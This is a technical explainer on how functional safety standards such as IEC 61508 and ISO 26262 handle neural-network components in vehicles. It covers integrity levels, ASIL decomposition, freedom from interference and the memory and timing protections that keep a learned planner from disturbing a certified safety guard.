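# Separating AI Components from Safety-Rated Software: Integrity Levels, Independence Evidence and Certification

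## Integrity levels, quality-managed software and learned components

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with machines whose safety depends on electrical equipment and software working correctly and on time. Its standards grade safety equipment by how much safety depends on it, and they restrict how software with a low grade may share a machine with software with a high grade. Most of these rules predate the use of neural networks in vehicles and robots. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such a component usually cannot meet the requirements for a high grade, but manufacturers still want to use its output to control brakes, motors and robot arms.

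In one design for a car that drives itself on ordinary roads, a neural network called the planner reads the sensors and proposes a speed and a steering angle several times a second. Before each proposal reaches the brakes and motors, a small conventional program called the guard checks it against fixed limits, such as how close the path may come to an obstacle and how sharply the wheels may turn. The guard passes on a proposal that stays within the limits and otherwise starts the fallback, a controlled stop. Engineers wrote the guard under the strictest rules for safety software but applied none of those rules to the planner.

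Cars with roughly this architecture already carry passengers. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories Waymo's generative model produces. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end AI driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Waymo's system, at least, matches the example only loosely, because its post does not state a safety grade for the checking layer and the learned model supplies some of the signals for validating trajectories.

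### Random and systematic faults

The standards grade safety functions, which must work to keep the risk from a hazard tolerable. One example is "stop the car before it reaches a person", which covers the whole chain from sensor through computer to brake.

Such a chain can fail because of a random hardware fault, as when a part wears out, corrodes or suffers a flipped memory bit. Engineers cannot predict when a particular part will develop one, but they can measure the fairly steady rate at which these faults occur across thousands of parts. A chain can also fail because of a systematic fault, which is a mistake somebody made in specifying, designing, installing or using it. A systematic fault produces the same failure whenever the triggering conditions return, and if the mistake is in the design, every copy sold has it. All software faults are systematic, since code does not wear out.

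Standards set failure-rate targets for hardware but grade software by the rigour of its development, because software failure rates are hard to measure. Evidence for a hardware failure rate can come from field use. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, cites a suggestion from the certification company Exida that this evidence cover 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which a thousand installed units would accumulate in 3.4 years. Software doesn't produce a similarly steady count of failures, since a fault can stay hidden for years until an unusual combination of conditions triggers it. Testing can't provide enough evidence either. Running a single copy for 100 million hours, the scale at which the higher grades operate, would take more than 11,000 years, and any change to the code puts the earlier hours in doubt.

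The standards therefore look at how developers built the software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for a more rigorous process when a failure would have worse effects. For cars, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reduce the idea to the principle that adequate rigour in development lowers the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This approach assumes that good practice is enough, and it does not measure the faults that remain.

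Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on hardwired relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen lists their reasons: software was less transparent than relays and harder to verify, its faults could stay hidden, and people could change it too easily. Neural networks now face much the same complaints. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, addressed these concerns for programmable controllers. It first appeared in 1998, and its current edition dates from 2010.

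### The SIL scale

IEC 61508 gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most demanding. Analysts estimate how often a hazardous event would occur without the function and compare that with the frequency they can tolerate. The difference is the risk reduction the function must provide. In Lundteigen's example, a dangerous situation arises once a year and the function may fail at most once in 200 demands, so the hazardous event happens about once in 200 years. That failure probability falls in the SIL 2 band.

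That measure suits functions that are called on less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve. For functions that act more often or continuously, like the guard in the car, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
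| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The highest failure rate in the SIL 3 band is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous running. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think systems at that level are unrealistic to build and operate, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

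The bands apply to what analysts can calculate, which is mostly random hardware failure. The level also sets the amount of work required, which a failure rate alone would not specify. IEC 61508 has tables of techniques that show how strongly each one is recommended at each level. For example, static analysis of error-prone language features has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, where a developer who skips it has to explain why.

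### Working out an ASIL

The road vehicle standard, ISO 26262, has its own scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. The level depends on three ratings of a hazardous event. Severity runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of being in a situation where the malfunction would be hazardous, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

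Suppose the car steers into the oncoming lane at speed on a two-lane road. Survival of a head-on collision is uncertain, so severity is S3. Cars meet oncoming traffic on most trips, so exposure is E4. Nobody on board is steering, so controllability is C3. This is the part of the table for S3, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce it:

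| Severity S3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The event is rated ASIL D. Adding the three class numbers gives the same rating as the full table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Only one of the 36 combinations is rated D, and half are rated QM.

Analysts assign these classes by judgement, and a change of one class moves the result by one level. If the driver is attentive and has both hands on the wheel, an analyst might argue for C2 and arrive at ASIL C. Abbaspour and colleagues expect ratings to rise as automation increases, because drivers will be less able to step in. The guard's own errors also need a rating, because braking hard for no reason is itself a hazard. The same paper rates some kinds of unintended braking at ASIL C.

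Engineers first assign an ASIL to a safety goal, here something like "the car shall not leave its lane unintentionally". The safety requirements they derive from the goal inherit its ASIL, down to the software. ISO 26262 allows some relief from this inheritance. Decomposition divides a requirement between redundant elements, and freedom from interference lets elements of different levels share a system when failures cannot spread between them.

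### What QM does and does not mean

The developer of a quality-managed (QM) component follows ordinary quality management. The component has no ASIL, and a functional safety argument cannot rely on it. In the car, the planner is QM because its builders have allocated no safety requirement to it. They have allocated the ASIL D requirement to the guard.

QM does not mean "harmless", though Abbaspour and colleagues report that people in the industry make this mistake. The hazard analysis behind an ASIL concerns malfunctions. A network that works exactly as built but misses a person in fog has a functional insufficiency, a hazardous limitation that involves no malfunction, and a QM rating does not rule that out. The rating also doesn't describe quality, since a planner with excellent test results and one with poor results are both QM if neither has a safety requirement to meet.

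### Two senses of "non-deterministic"

A common objection to certifying neural networks is that they are non-deterministic. The word has two meanings here, and one causes much more trouble than the other.

The definition in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) covers processes in which the same inputs can produce different outputs. One cause is sampling. *BridgeGuard* (2026), a paper on diffusion-based driving, explains that generative planners model a distribution over future trajectories because a busy scene allows several plausible manoeuvres, which a single prediction may not represent. Two samples from that distribution may give the car different paths.

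Computer arithmetic is another cause, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Summing one set of eight numbers in shuffled orders gave 102 different results. Different hardware and software platforms can run the same network's operations in different orders. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme's *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* reports that one image network, given the same input, produced different results across platforms and sometimes on the same platform.

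Parallel execution can give repeatable results, so the claim in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that it always introduces non-determinism looks too strong. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor and got bit-for-bit identical answers. It traced most of the variation that users of language models see to the number of requests a server handles together, which changes with traffic. The remedy was to make each calculation add its numbers in the same order whatever the load. A car has no other users to serve, and its manufacturer chooses the chip, the libraries and the batch size. With those fixed, and with a fixed seed for any sampling, engineers should be able to remove most run-to-run variation, though the software would run somewhat slower.

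The second meaning survives all of that. It is behaviour on new inputs that nobody can predict from the design. Pai treats a trained network that has stopped learning as a fixed function *f* from inputs to outputs. Given the same input, it returns the same response every time, right or wrong, so its errors are systematic. What nobody knows is which of the inputs it has never met will produce a wrong one. Pai defines a probability of failure for such a function:

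Pr(*f*(x) ≠ y) = Σₓ **1**(x) · Pr(x)

Here y is the correct response to x, **1**(x) is 1 when the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs in use. The network is deterministic, so the randomness in this formula comes entirely from which inputs it meets on the road. This lets us assign a probability to failures caused by a systematic fault, and Pai uses the idea to derive the required detection rate for an aircraft's sign detector from a safety target. The probability is only as accurate as the estimate of Pr(x), though. A planner with a tiny failure probability on one city's roads can have a much larger one in another city or season.

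The second sense should worry an assessor more. Suppose the planner, frozen and fully repeatable, correctly avoids a man carrying a ladder. Repeating that test adds no information, and the pass does not guarantee that the planner will avoid a man carrying a ladder at another angle. Conventional code can surprise people as well, but reviewers can reason from its text. A reviewer who reads "if the gap is under five metres, brake" knows what the program should do at 4.9 metres and at 3.2 without testing either. Run-to-run variation is still a nuisance because engineers may be unable to replay a failure to study it, but they have ways to remove it.

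*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), on lessons from aviation certification, conflates the two senses. It argues that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assumes the same output for the same input and that a trained network breaks this assumption. A frozen network need not break it. The paper makes a better point, about the second sense, by quoting CoDANN II, a report on design assurance for neural networks, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

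### Why the software rules fit trained networks badly

Salay and Czarnecki, at the University of Waterloo, went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement to see which ones could apply to machine learning. They assessed the 2011 edition, which is now out of date, but their work remains a clear account of where the difficulty lies. That part of the standard calls for 83 methods, from coding guidelines to test coverage. Many of them are hard to apply to trained networks because the networks have no complete specification and people cannot read their logic.

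Requirements tracing is difficult for learned components because they lack a complete specification. Under the standard, a developer should refine each safety requirement into a design and then into code, checking each step against the previous one. The requirement "identify pedestrians" can be traced up to a hazard, but it cannot be refined in this way because nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Developers use training images instead, but a finite set of images does not define what the network should do in all other cases. Checking the network against those images does not verify it either, because training has already fitted it to them.

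Code walk-throughs and inspections depend on a person following the program's reasoning, but a neural network's reasoning is unreadable because it is encoded in its weights, a long list of numbers. Salay and Czarnecki point out that readable logic would help even without a specification, since any human reviewer is an expert at recognising pedestrians and could spot errors in it.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, such as the share of its statements or branches. In conventional code, an unexercised branch could contain an undetected fault. A typical neural network runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one test can execute nearly every statement and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned. Researchers have proposed alternative measures that count activated neurons.

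Salay and Czarnecki scored the share of methods that would still apply, giving "highly recommended" ones double weight and averaging over the four ASILs. With readable logic but no specification, the score is 0.50 for verification methods and 0.52 for testing methods. With a specification but unreadable logic, it is 0.97 for testing but only 0.26 for verification. The earlier *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined the 34 techniques for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to trained models at all. The "highly recommended" techniques that carried over directly were mostly those for the lower ASILs, whereas a planner in a car with an ASIL D hazard needs those for the highest. Both results are counts of methods that the researchers classified by their own judgement, and they do not measure how much each method contributes to safety.

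ISO 26262 also fits learned components poorly in how it treats failed tests. It tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failure, because nobody can eliminate it. Developers can correct every software error on a known input, so the standard treats each failed software test as serious. Neural networks routinely fail some share of their tests, and retraining to fix one failure can change behaviour elsewhere. A learned component is therefore software that, like hardware, has a persistent error rate, and the standard does not provide for that combination. On Lundteigen's reading, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit artificial intelligence at all, because the properties it calls for in safety software include a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour.

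## What the standards require when software of different integrity levels meets

A planner that cannot achieve an ASIL may still run in the same car, and often on the same computer, as a guard component that has one. The rules for mixing integrity levels were written for ordinary software, such as a display program running beside a brake controller. By default, all the software must meet the highest level assigned to any component, unless developers have evidence that the components are separated.

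### The highest level applies by default

Clause 7.4.2.9 of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, requires developers to treat all software that implements safety functions of different SILs as belonging to the highest of those SILs, unless they can show adequate independence between the functions. They must document the justification. A similar rule covers software that combines safety and non-safety functions. In the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a set of templates for assessors, separation covers memory, processor time, input and output, and the operating system's data structures.

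"Independence" in this clause means separation in space (memory) and in time (access to the processor), which is close to what ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference. The association's templates also accept a design where independence can be violated but the violations are controlled. *AXI-REALM* (2025), a paper on chip hardware for mixed systems, joins the two conditions with "and", so that both are required, which would make the clause stricter.

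The default exists because a bug in one component can make another unsafe. In the car, a planner bug that writes past the end of an array could reach the memory where the guard keeps its minimum distance to an obstacle and change 2 metres to 0. The guard would then approve paths that touch pedestrians, even though its own code is correct and its developers followed every ASIL D method. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, compares unseparated software to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

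ISO 26262 has the same default in Part 9, clause 6, which sets criteria for the coexistence of elements. An element is any part of the system, in hardware or software. When parts with different ASILs sit inside one element, a part may keep its lower level only if developers have evidence that it cannot interfere with the higher-level parts. Otherwise, it takes the higher ASIL. The rule also applies to QM parts. A microcontroller that runs functions with several ASILs likewise inherits the highest of them (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011, *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*).

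Both standards therefore depend on the quality of the separation evidence. Ladkin (2013) noted in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules* that IEC 61508 requires an analysis of non-interference, and asked how anyone establishes that the analysis was done well.

### Mixed and maximum designs

ZVEI describes two ways of building a control unit that contains both safety-related and ordinary software. In one, the "maximum ASIL" design, developers write everything to the highest ASIL present. This requires no partitions, avoids the run-time overhead of separation, and makes the ordinary functions more reliable. But it takes much more development work, including on software with no safety task, which must meet an added requirement not to disturb the rest. Errors that survive development can still spread, because nothing in the design stops them. Third-party software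 is hard to include when nobody outside the supplier knows how it was developed.

The developers of a learned planner may know exactly how they trained it and still be unable to apply the ASIL D methods, for the reasons Salay and Czarnecki found. In that case, the manufacturer cannot develop all the software to ASIL D and has to separate the planner from the ASIL D software instead.

In a "mixed ASIL" design, only the safety-related elements and the mechanism that separates them from the rest need the highest level. The mechanism needs that level because the guard's integrity depends on the separation. ZVEI lists the drawbacks as a more complex design, a redesign of older software with tightly linked parts, and processor time lost in switching between partitions. It therefore advises keeping interaction across the boundary low. This suits the planner fairly well, since it only needs to send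 the guard a short proposal several times a second. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) adds that integrity levels restrict which functions may share tasks and memory, and that this matters more on chips whose cores and memory regions have different safety properties.

The separation mechanism can either prevent interference or detect it and limit its effects. ZVEI accepts detection if the degraded system is still safe. Many machines meet this condition because they can switch off, but a car at motorway speed cannot do so safely. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard rests on a tacit assumption that switching off a faulty function leaves the vehicle safe, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep operating. If the planner disrupts the guard and a watchdog detects this, something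 must still steer the car to a stop, and the planner must not be able to disrupt that either.

### Coexistence and decomposition

ISO 26262 lets an element stay below the highest ASIL in two ways. Coexistence applies to elements with different functions, where only the higher-ASIL element has to meet the safety requirement. Decomposition applies to redundant elements that share the requirement.

Coexistence and decomposition call for different evidence. The certification company Exida explains the difference using two kinds of failure. In a cascading failure, one element fails and makes another fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event makes several elements fail, and none of them causes the others to fail. Coexistence requires freedom from interference, which is the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. Decomposition requires independence, which is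 the absence of both kinds of failure.

If a dip in the supply voltage resets the computer that runs both the planner and the guard, neither has caused the other to fail. They still have freedom from interference, but they are not independent. Under coexistence, the guard alone carries the ASIL D requirement, so its engineers already have to deal with its power supply. Under decomposition, the dip invalidates the safety argument, because each element is supposed to keep working when the other fails.

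Exida also distinguishes between "freedom from interference" and "interference" as the coexistence clause uses the word. In that clause, interference is only from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to an element with a higher one. Two ASIL B elements that crash each other lack freedom from interference, but this does not count as interference under the clause.

The permitted decompositions are few. The letter in brackets records the level of the original requirement.

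| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two levels in every permitted pair add up to the original level. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives the main reasons for using such splits: an element may be too complex to reach a high ASIL, the work may cost too much, or the element may come from outside the ISO 26262 process. At least the first reason applies to a learned planner.

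ASIL decomposition applies only if the two elements are sufficiently independent and each can meet the original requirement by itself. Without that independence, both requirements return to the initial ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The second condition is harder to judge for a learned component, which meets a requirement most of the time but fails on inputs nobody has listed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls checking these conditions "non-trivial" when the elements involve such uncertainty, and proposes a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limitations interact.

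Decomposition also lowers fewer requirements than its users sometimes hope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) excludes requirements on random hardware failure from decomposition, and the reviews, audits and assessments that confirm safety stay at the integrity level of the original safety goal. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the standard's development, reports that companies apply the method in different ways, some of them inconsistent with its intent.

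### Why the QM half of a split earns no credit

Shortly before the first edition of ISO 26262 appeared, Favaro and Piovesan worked through an ASIL D example. A processor reads several sensors and switches on a motor, and the safety goal is to avoid switching it on by mistake. Every part of the chain starts at ASIL D. The motor turns only if it receives precisely timed signals on three phases, which a broken driver circuit could not produce. The driver, the motor and the command line between the processor and the driver cannot violate the goal by themselves, so they drop to QM without any decomposition. This would not have been possible with a motor that ran on continuous current.

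The hazard analysis then shows that a mistaken start is dangerous only above a certain vehicle speed, so the engineers add a check that blocks the motor above that speed. Adding the check does not by itself change any ASIL. To lower the level of the main software, they would have to show that the check is independent of it. On one processor, the two share an operating system, firmware, memory and the arithmetic unit. Favaro and Piovesan find too many problems with this arrangement and move the check to a programmable gate array, a simple chip that runs no software, has its own clock and power supply, and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. The array disables the motor driver above the threshold, whatever the processor commands.

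The result is a D(D) + QM(D) split, with the array at ASIL D and the application software at QM. The array has to meet the whole ASIL D requirement on its own, so it would still block the motor above the threshold if the processor's software sent random commands. The split allows the QM software to be present, but the safety argument does not rely on that software working correctly.

In the car, the manufacturer cannot build the guard to ASIL C just because the planner has driven a million kilometres without a collision. The planner would need to be developed to ASIL A and be independent of the guard. Since the guard is already assigned the full requirement, the manufacturer can usually treat the pair as a case of coexistence and show only freedom from interference, which is easier than showing independence.

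Favaro and Piovesan considered the splits that give credit to both halves. They rejected B(D) + B(D) because it needed two processors with deliberately different software, which they judged prohibitively expensive. C(D) + A(D) remained possible, with the processor at C and the simple safety element at A. This reverses the intuitive assignment because a safety element inherited from an earlier design could be too simple to meet a level above A.

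### When the guard uses the planner's data

Both routes are easiest to apply when the elements interact little, but the guard is designed to read what the planner sends. ZVEI's guideline treats data that passes through QM software on its way to an ASIL calculation as a separate fault class and offers two defences.

A plausibility check compares a value with earlier values or with another source. In ZVEI's example, a message reports a speed of 0 km/h only 20 milliseconds after another reported 100 km/h. That would require a deceleration of about 140 g, while hard braking on a dry road reaches about 1 g, so the receiver rejects the message. According to the guideline, the chance of detecting an error depends strongly on which faults the designers assumed. For example, this check would miss an incorrect speed that drifted down gradually.

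End-to-end protection detects more of the errors that arise in transit. The sender attaches a message counter and a checksum, a short number computed from the message's contents. The receiver recomputes the checksum, and a mismatch means the data changed. If the counter skips or repeats, a message was lost or duplicated, and if no message arrives by the deadline, the sender or the link has stopped. With this protection, a message can cross QM drivers and networks, since the receiver will very probably notice if they damage it. The 61508 Association's templates list similar dangers for communications, including corruption, delay, deletion, insertion and messages in the wrong order.

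None of these checks tests whether the sender was right. Suppose the guard has no obstacle sensor of its own and relies on the planner's network for the distance to the nearest obstacle. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a man is standing 12 metres ahead. The network misses him and reports the parked van behind him, 40 metres away. The message has the right counter and a valid checksum. A tenth of a second later the network reports 39 metres, a drop that matches the car's speed, so the plausibility check passes too. The guard approves the path, and the car reaches the man about a second later.

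ZVEI's steering-lock example has the same structure. The lock may engage only when the car is stationary, and the speed arrives over the network from another control unit. A false reading of zero could lock the steering of a moving car, so the engineers accept a zero only after the end-to-end check has passed. They also require the speed signal to be ASIL D where it enters the software. The software team cannot meet this requirement alone, so it has to pass it back to the engineers responsible for the whole system.

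The integrity level that a data source needs depends on how the guard uses its data. The planner's steering angle is a request, which the guard can check against a limit without relying on the planner, provided that the guard sends on the same copy it checked. The guard uses the distance to the nearest obstacle to decide whether to allow that request, so if the distance is wrong, the decision is wrong too. Whatever supplies the distance therefore takes on the guard's ASIL D requirement. A network that supplies it cannot remain QM, even if its partition keeps it from disturbing the guard's memory or timing. The guard could compare the network's distance with a radar reading and brake for the nearer of the two, but then the radar has to carry the safety requirement.

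Freedom from interference does not cover this case, because the network's miss is a functional insufficiency, not a malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* leaves the nominal performance of systems out of scope. Even with complete evidence that the planner never interferes with the guard, the car could still hit someone.

### Haworth's objection

The definition of freedom from interference may have a gap even when no data is false. Under the 2011 definitions in ISO 26262, freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures, a cascading failure begins when an element fails, and an element fails when it can no longer perform its function as required. In *A question about ISO26262* (2017), a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, the operating-system developer David Haworth took these definitions literally and objected that, without a protection mechanism,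 an element could make another fail "while still continuing to perform its own function flawlessly".

A planner can drive perfectly but keep the memory so busy that the guard finishes its check too late. The planner has not failed, so no cascading failure has occurred. On the literal reading, the two elements have freedom from interference even though the guard is missing its deadlines.

Rae, replying in the same thread, thought the wording probably came from IEC 61508, which focuses on safety functions. Rae argued that the problem disappears if "failure" means being unable to meet requirements, including safety requirements, and that an engineer who refused to fix the planner because it had not technically failed would have more serious problems than the wording. This works if a written requirement says that the planner must not delay the guard. A QM planner has no safety requirements by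 default, so on Rae's reading the fault would be the missing requirement.

Thomas agreed that an element could meet its specification and still block another by taking too many processor cycles, holding a shared resource or using the same storage. Thomas did not want to rely on the definition of failure, because assessing everything that every element might do is generally impractical. Instead, Thomas argued, engineers should show that no lower-integrity element can disrupt the safety-critical one, which generally requires architectural protection such as separate processors or a high-integrity scheduler. This approach suits a neural network best because it requires no assumptions about how the network behaves.

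Ward, of the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, reported that drafts of the second edition contained guidance on "dependent failure initiators", which Ward believed would cover an element that operates normally but causes a timing conflict. The 2018 edition added guidance on dependent failures, including an annex on how to identify them, but its definition of failure, read literally, still does not cover such an element. In the version that FAME's *Failure* (2025) adapts for automated driving, failure is the termination of an intended behaviour because of a fault, and the planner's intended behaviour never stops.

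The thread then turned to whether any claim of non-interference on a single processor is credible. Pont was sceptical of every such claim, though sometimes less so of a claim that the system would detect interference. Chapman offered a counterexample, SHOLIS, which advises naval crews on operating helicopters from ships. In 1996 its developers ran SIL 4 and lower-level modules in one program and one address space, with no operating system and no hardware protection. They argued for the separation by analysing the code, using mathematical proof, information-flow checks and bounds on execution time. When Pont remained doubtful, Chapman added that the system had gone into service.

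Bishop replied that the team seemed to have used SIL 4 techniques for the lower-level modules as well, "which would be OK". If so, SHOLIS is closer to a maximum design than to an exception to the default rule. Engineers could attempt parts of that analysis on the code that runs a neural network, since the code's memory use and running time do not depend on whether the network drives well, but they could not extend it to the network's driving.

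### How other sectors draw the line

Aviation, rail and medical standards have the same default in different terms. Under DO-178C, airborne software has levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. If developers cannot show that software components are partitioned, the components count as one and take the level of the worst failure they could contribute to. The software that enforces the partitions needs at least the highest level among the components it separates. ZVEI's guideline requires the same of the separating mechanism in a car.

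EN 50716, the European rail software standard, replaced EN 50128 in 2023. It grades software from "basic integrity" up to SIL 4. When software combines components of different levels, all of them are treated as the highest level unless there is evidence that they are independent. IEC 62304, for medical device software, has three classes, with class C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Every part of a class C system is also class C unless the manufacturer documents why a part can have a lower class, including how it is segregated from the rest. One accepted way to segregate parts is to run them on separate processors with no shared resources.

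The process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, go furthest in physical separation. Under IEC 61511, a plant normally has one system that controls the process and a separate safety system that shuts it down. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes designs ranging from two unconnected systems, through systems joined by a simple data link or a shared network, to a single controller that performs both functions. There were still few single-controller designs at the time, and the association considered it harder to demonstrate that their control and safety functions were independent.

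One reason the association gives for separation is that engineers can change the control system, which they do far more often than the safety system, without reopening the safety case each time. This reason is directly relevant to learned components. Separation also covers the wiring, valves and sensors, as well as the computers. A shutdown system that reads its own pressure sensor does not depend on the control system's measurement, so it is protected from false data from that system as well as from interference. A car's guard can likewise measure speed independently by reading the wheel sensors, but no comparably simple sensor can identify the object ahead as a person.

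## Evidence that a lower-level component cannot disturb a higher-level one

To keep the planner at QM beside an ASIL D guard, the manufacturer has to show an assessor that nothing the planner does can stop the guard from working. Engineers have long dealt with this problem. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* describes a motion and drive controller in which 41% of the software components are QM and 28% are ASIL D. A neural network makes the problem harder because it moves far more data through memory than ordinary control software, and because it usually runs on an accelerator, such as a GPU, that needs a large driver.

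ISO 26262 names three kinds of interference. Memory interference affects the guard's stored data or the processor's registers. Timing and execution interference makes the guard run late or not at all. Communication interference corrupts, delays or loses data sent between elements.

Clause 7.4.2.9 of IEC 61508-3 calls for separation in memory and time. Annex F, on non-interference between software elements on a single computer, uses the terms spatial and temporal independence for this separation. The annex is advisory in both the current edition (IEC, 2010) and a draft of the next one, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025).

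### Mechanisms that prevent and mechanisms that detect

Most of the mechanisms in this table come from ZVEI's guideline. The last column gives evidence that an assessor can check.

| Fault | Mechanism | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner overwrites the guard's data | Memory protection unit | Prevents | Region settings; test with deliberate forbidden writes |
| Same | Inverse copies or checksums | Detects | Test that altered values trigger the fallback in time |
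| Same | Memory markers | Detects some cases | Overflow tests |
| Planner's stack outgrows its space | Memory protection unit | Prevents | As above |
| Same | Stack range check, markers | Detects some cases | Overflow tests; measured stack use |
| Planner changes the guard's hardware settings | Register locks | Prevents | List of locked registers |
| Same | Regular comparison with expected settings | Detects | Test with altered registers |
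| Planner's code refers directly to the guard's functions or data | Link-time interface check | Prevents, before release | Linker report |
| Guard runs late or stops | Watchdog, time-slice monitoring | Detects | Test with a delayed guard |
| Guard skips a step | Program-flow supervision | Detects | Test with steps removed or reordered |
| Planner's interrupts crowd out the guard's | Higher priority for the guard's interrupts | Prevents | Priority settings; timing analysis |
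| Same | Monitoring of interrupt rates | Detects | Test with an interrupt flood |
| Planner's memory traffic slows the guard | Bandwidth budgets | Prevents, if tight enough | Worst-case timing on the real chip |
| Message damaged, lost or late | End-to-end checks | Detects | Test with damaged and missing messages |

A memory protection unit (MPU) is a circuit that checks each address a processor core accesses against the memory regions the running software may use. If the planner tries to overwrite the guard's minimum distance to an obstacle, the MPU blocks the write. According to ZVEI, ASIL C and D typically require this protection.

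Without an MPU, engineers can store the distance twice, once normally and once with every bit flipped. If a stray write changes 2 metres to 0, the copies no longer match, and the guard can start the fallback. But the guard has to compare the copies soon enough, because with a check every 100 milliseconds, a car moving at 10 metres per second may travel a metre with the wrong limit. Markers, which are known patterns that engineers place between memory regions and check regularly, are weaker still because a stray write that lands beyond the marker leaves it intact.

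An MPU checks only its own core's memory accesses. An accelerator reads and writes main memory through a separate path, so a planner on a GPU could bypass the guard's MPU. A second unit, often called an IOMMU or system MMU, has to restrict the accelerator to the planner's memory, and the assessor should ask for its settings too.

A watchdog monitors timing with a timer that the guard must reset regularly, and starts a safe reaction if the reset does not arrive. ZVEI recommends a window mode, in which a reset that comes too early also counts as a fault. Resets on schedule do not show that the guard did its work properly, since a guard that skips the obstacle check can still reset the timer on time. Program-flow supervision can detect the skipped step. The guard reports checkpoints as it reads a proposal, checks the distance, checks the steering and sends the command, and a supervisor compares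 their order and time stamps with the expected sequence. ZVEI considers program-flow supervision necessary, as a rule, only for ASIL C and D.

Interrupts need their own protection because they can suspend whatever is running. If a QM camera driver generates ten times the expected number of interrupts, the guard may not get enough processor time. Giving the guard's interrupts higher priority prevents some of this delay. A monitor can also check that QM interrupts arrive at the expected rate and that the guard's interrupts remain enabled.

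For the link-time check, engineers list the guard functions that the planner's code may call, create a dummy module containing only those functions, and link the planner's code against it during the build. The linker reports any other reference to the guard as an error. The check catches references by name but not a pointer that the planner's code miscalculates at run time, so it does not replace an MPU.

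Communication faults mostly have to be detected, because the planner and the guard must exchange data. The guard can use end-to-end checks to detect a damaged or late proposal, but it also needs a safe response. In *Jiao*, a robot control architecture by Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026), the receiver drops a corrupted message and requests another, and persistent corruption leads to a safe stop. If messages stop arriving, a separate safety partition can cut the motors and apply the brakes. The design has not yet been tested with systematic fault injection, in which engineers cause such faults on purpose.

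### The software beneath the network

An MPU's protection depends on the software that configures it. The operating system typically reconfigures the MPU whenever it switches tasks. If a bug there adds the guard's memory to the planner's permitted regions, the MPU will allow the planner to overwrite the guard's limits. The separating mechanism therefore needs the highest integrity level.

This rule extends to all software with full access to the hardware. ZVEI notes that such software poses a higher risk and advises developers to account for this, for instance by following the required ASIL. On a typical Linux system, the kernel and much of the GPU driver have this access. If the guard runs as an ordinary program on that system, an error in the kernel or the driver can corrupt it, so both would need to meet ASIL D. That would be very difficult for a general-purpose kernel and a GPU driver,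 even though neither makes driving decisions.

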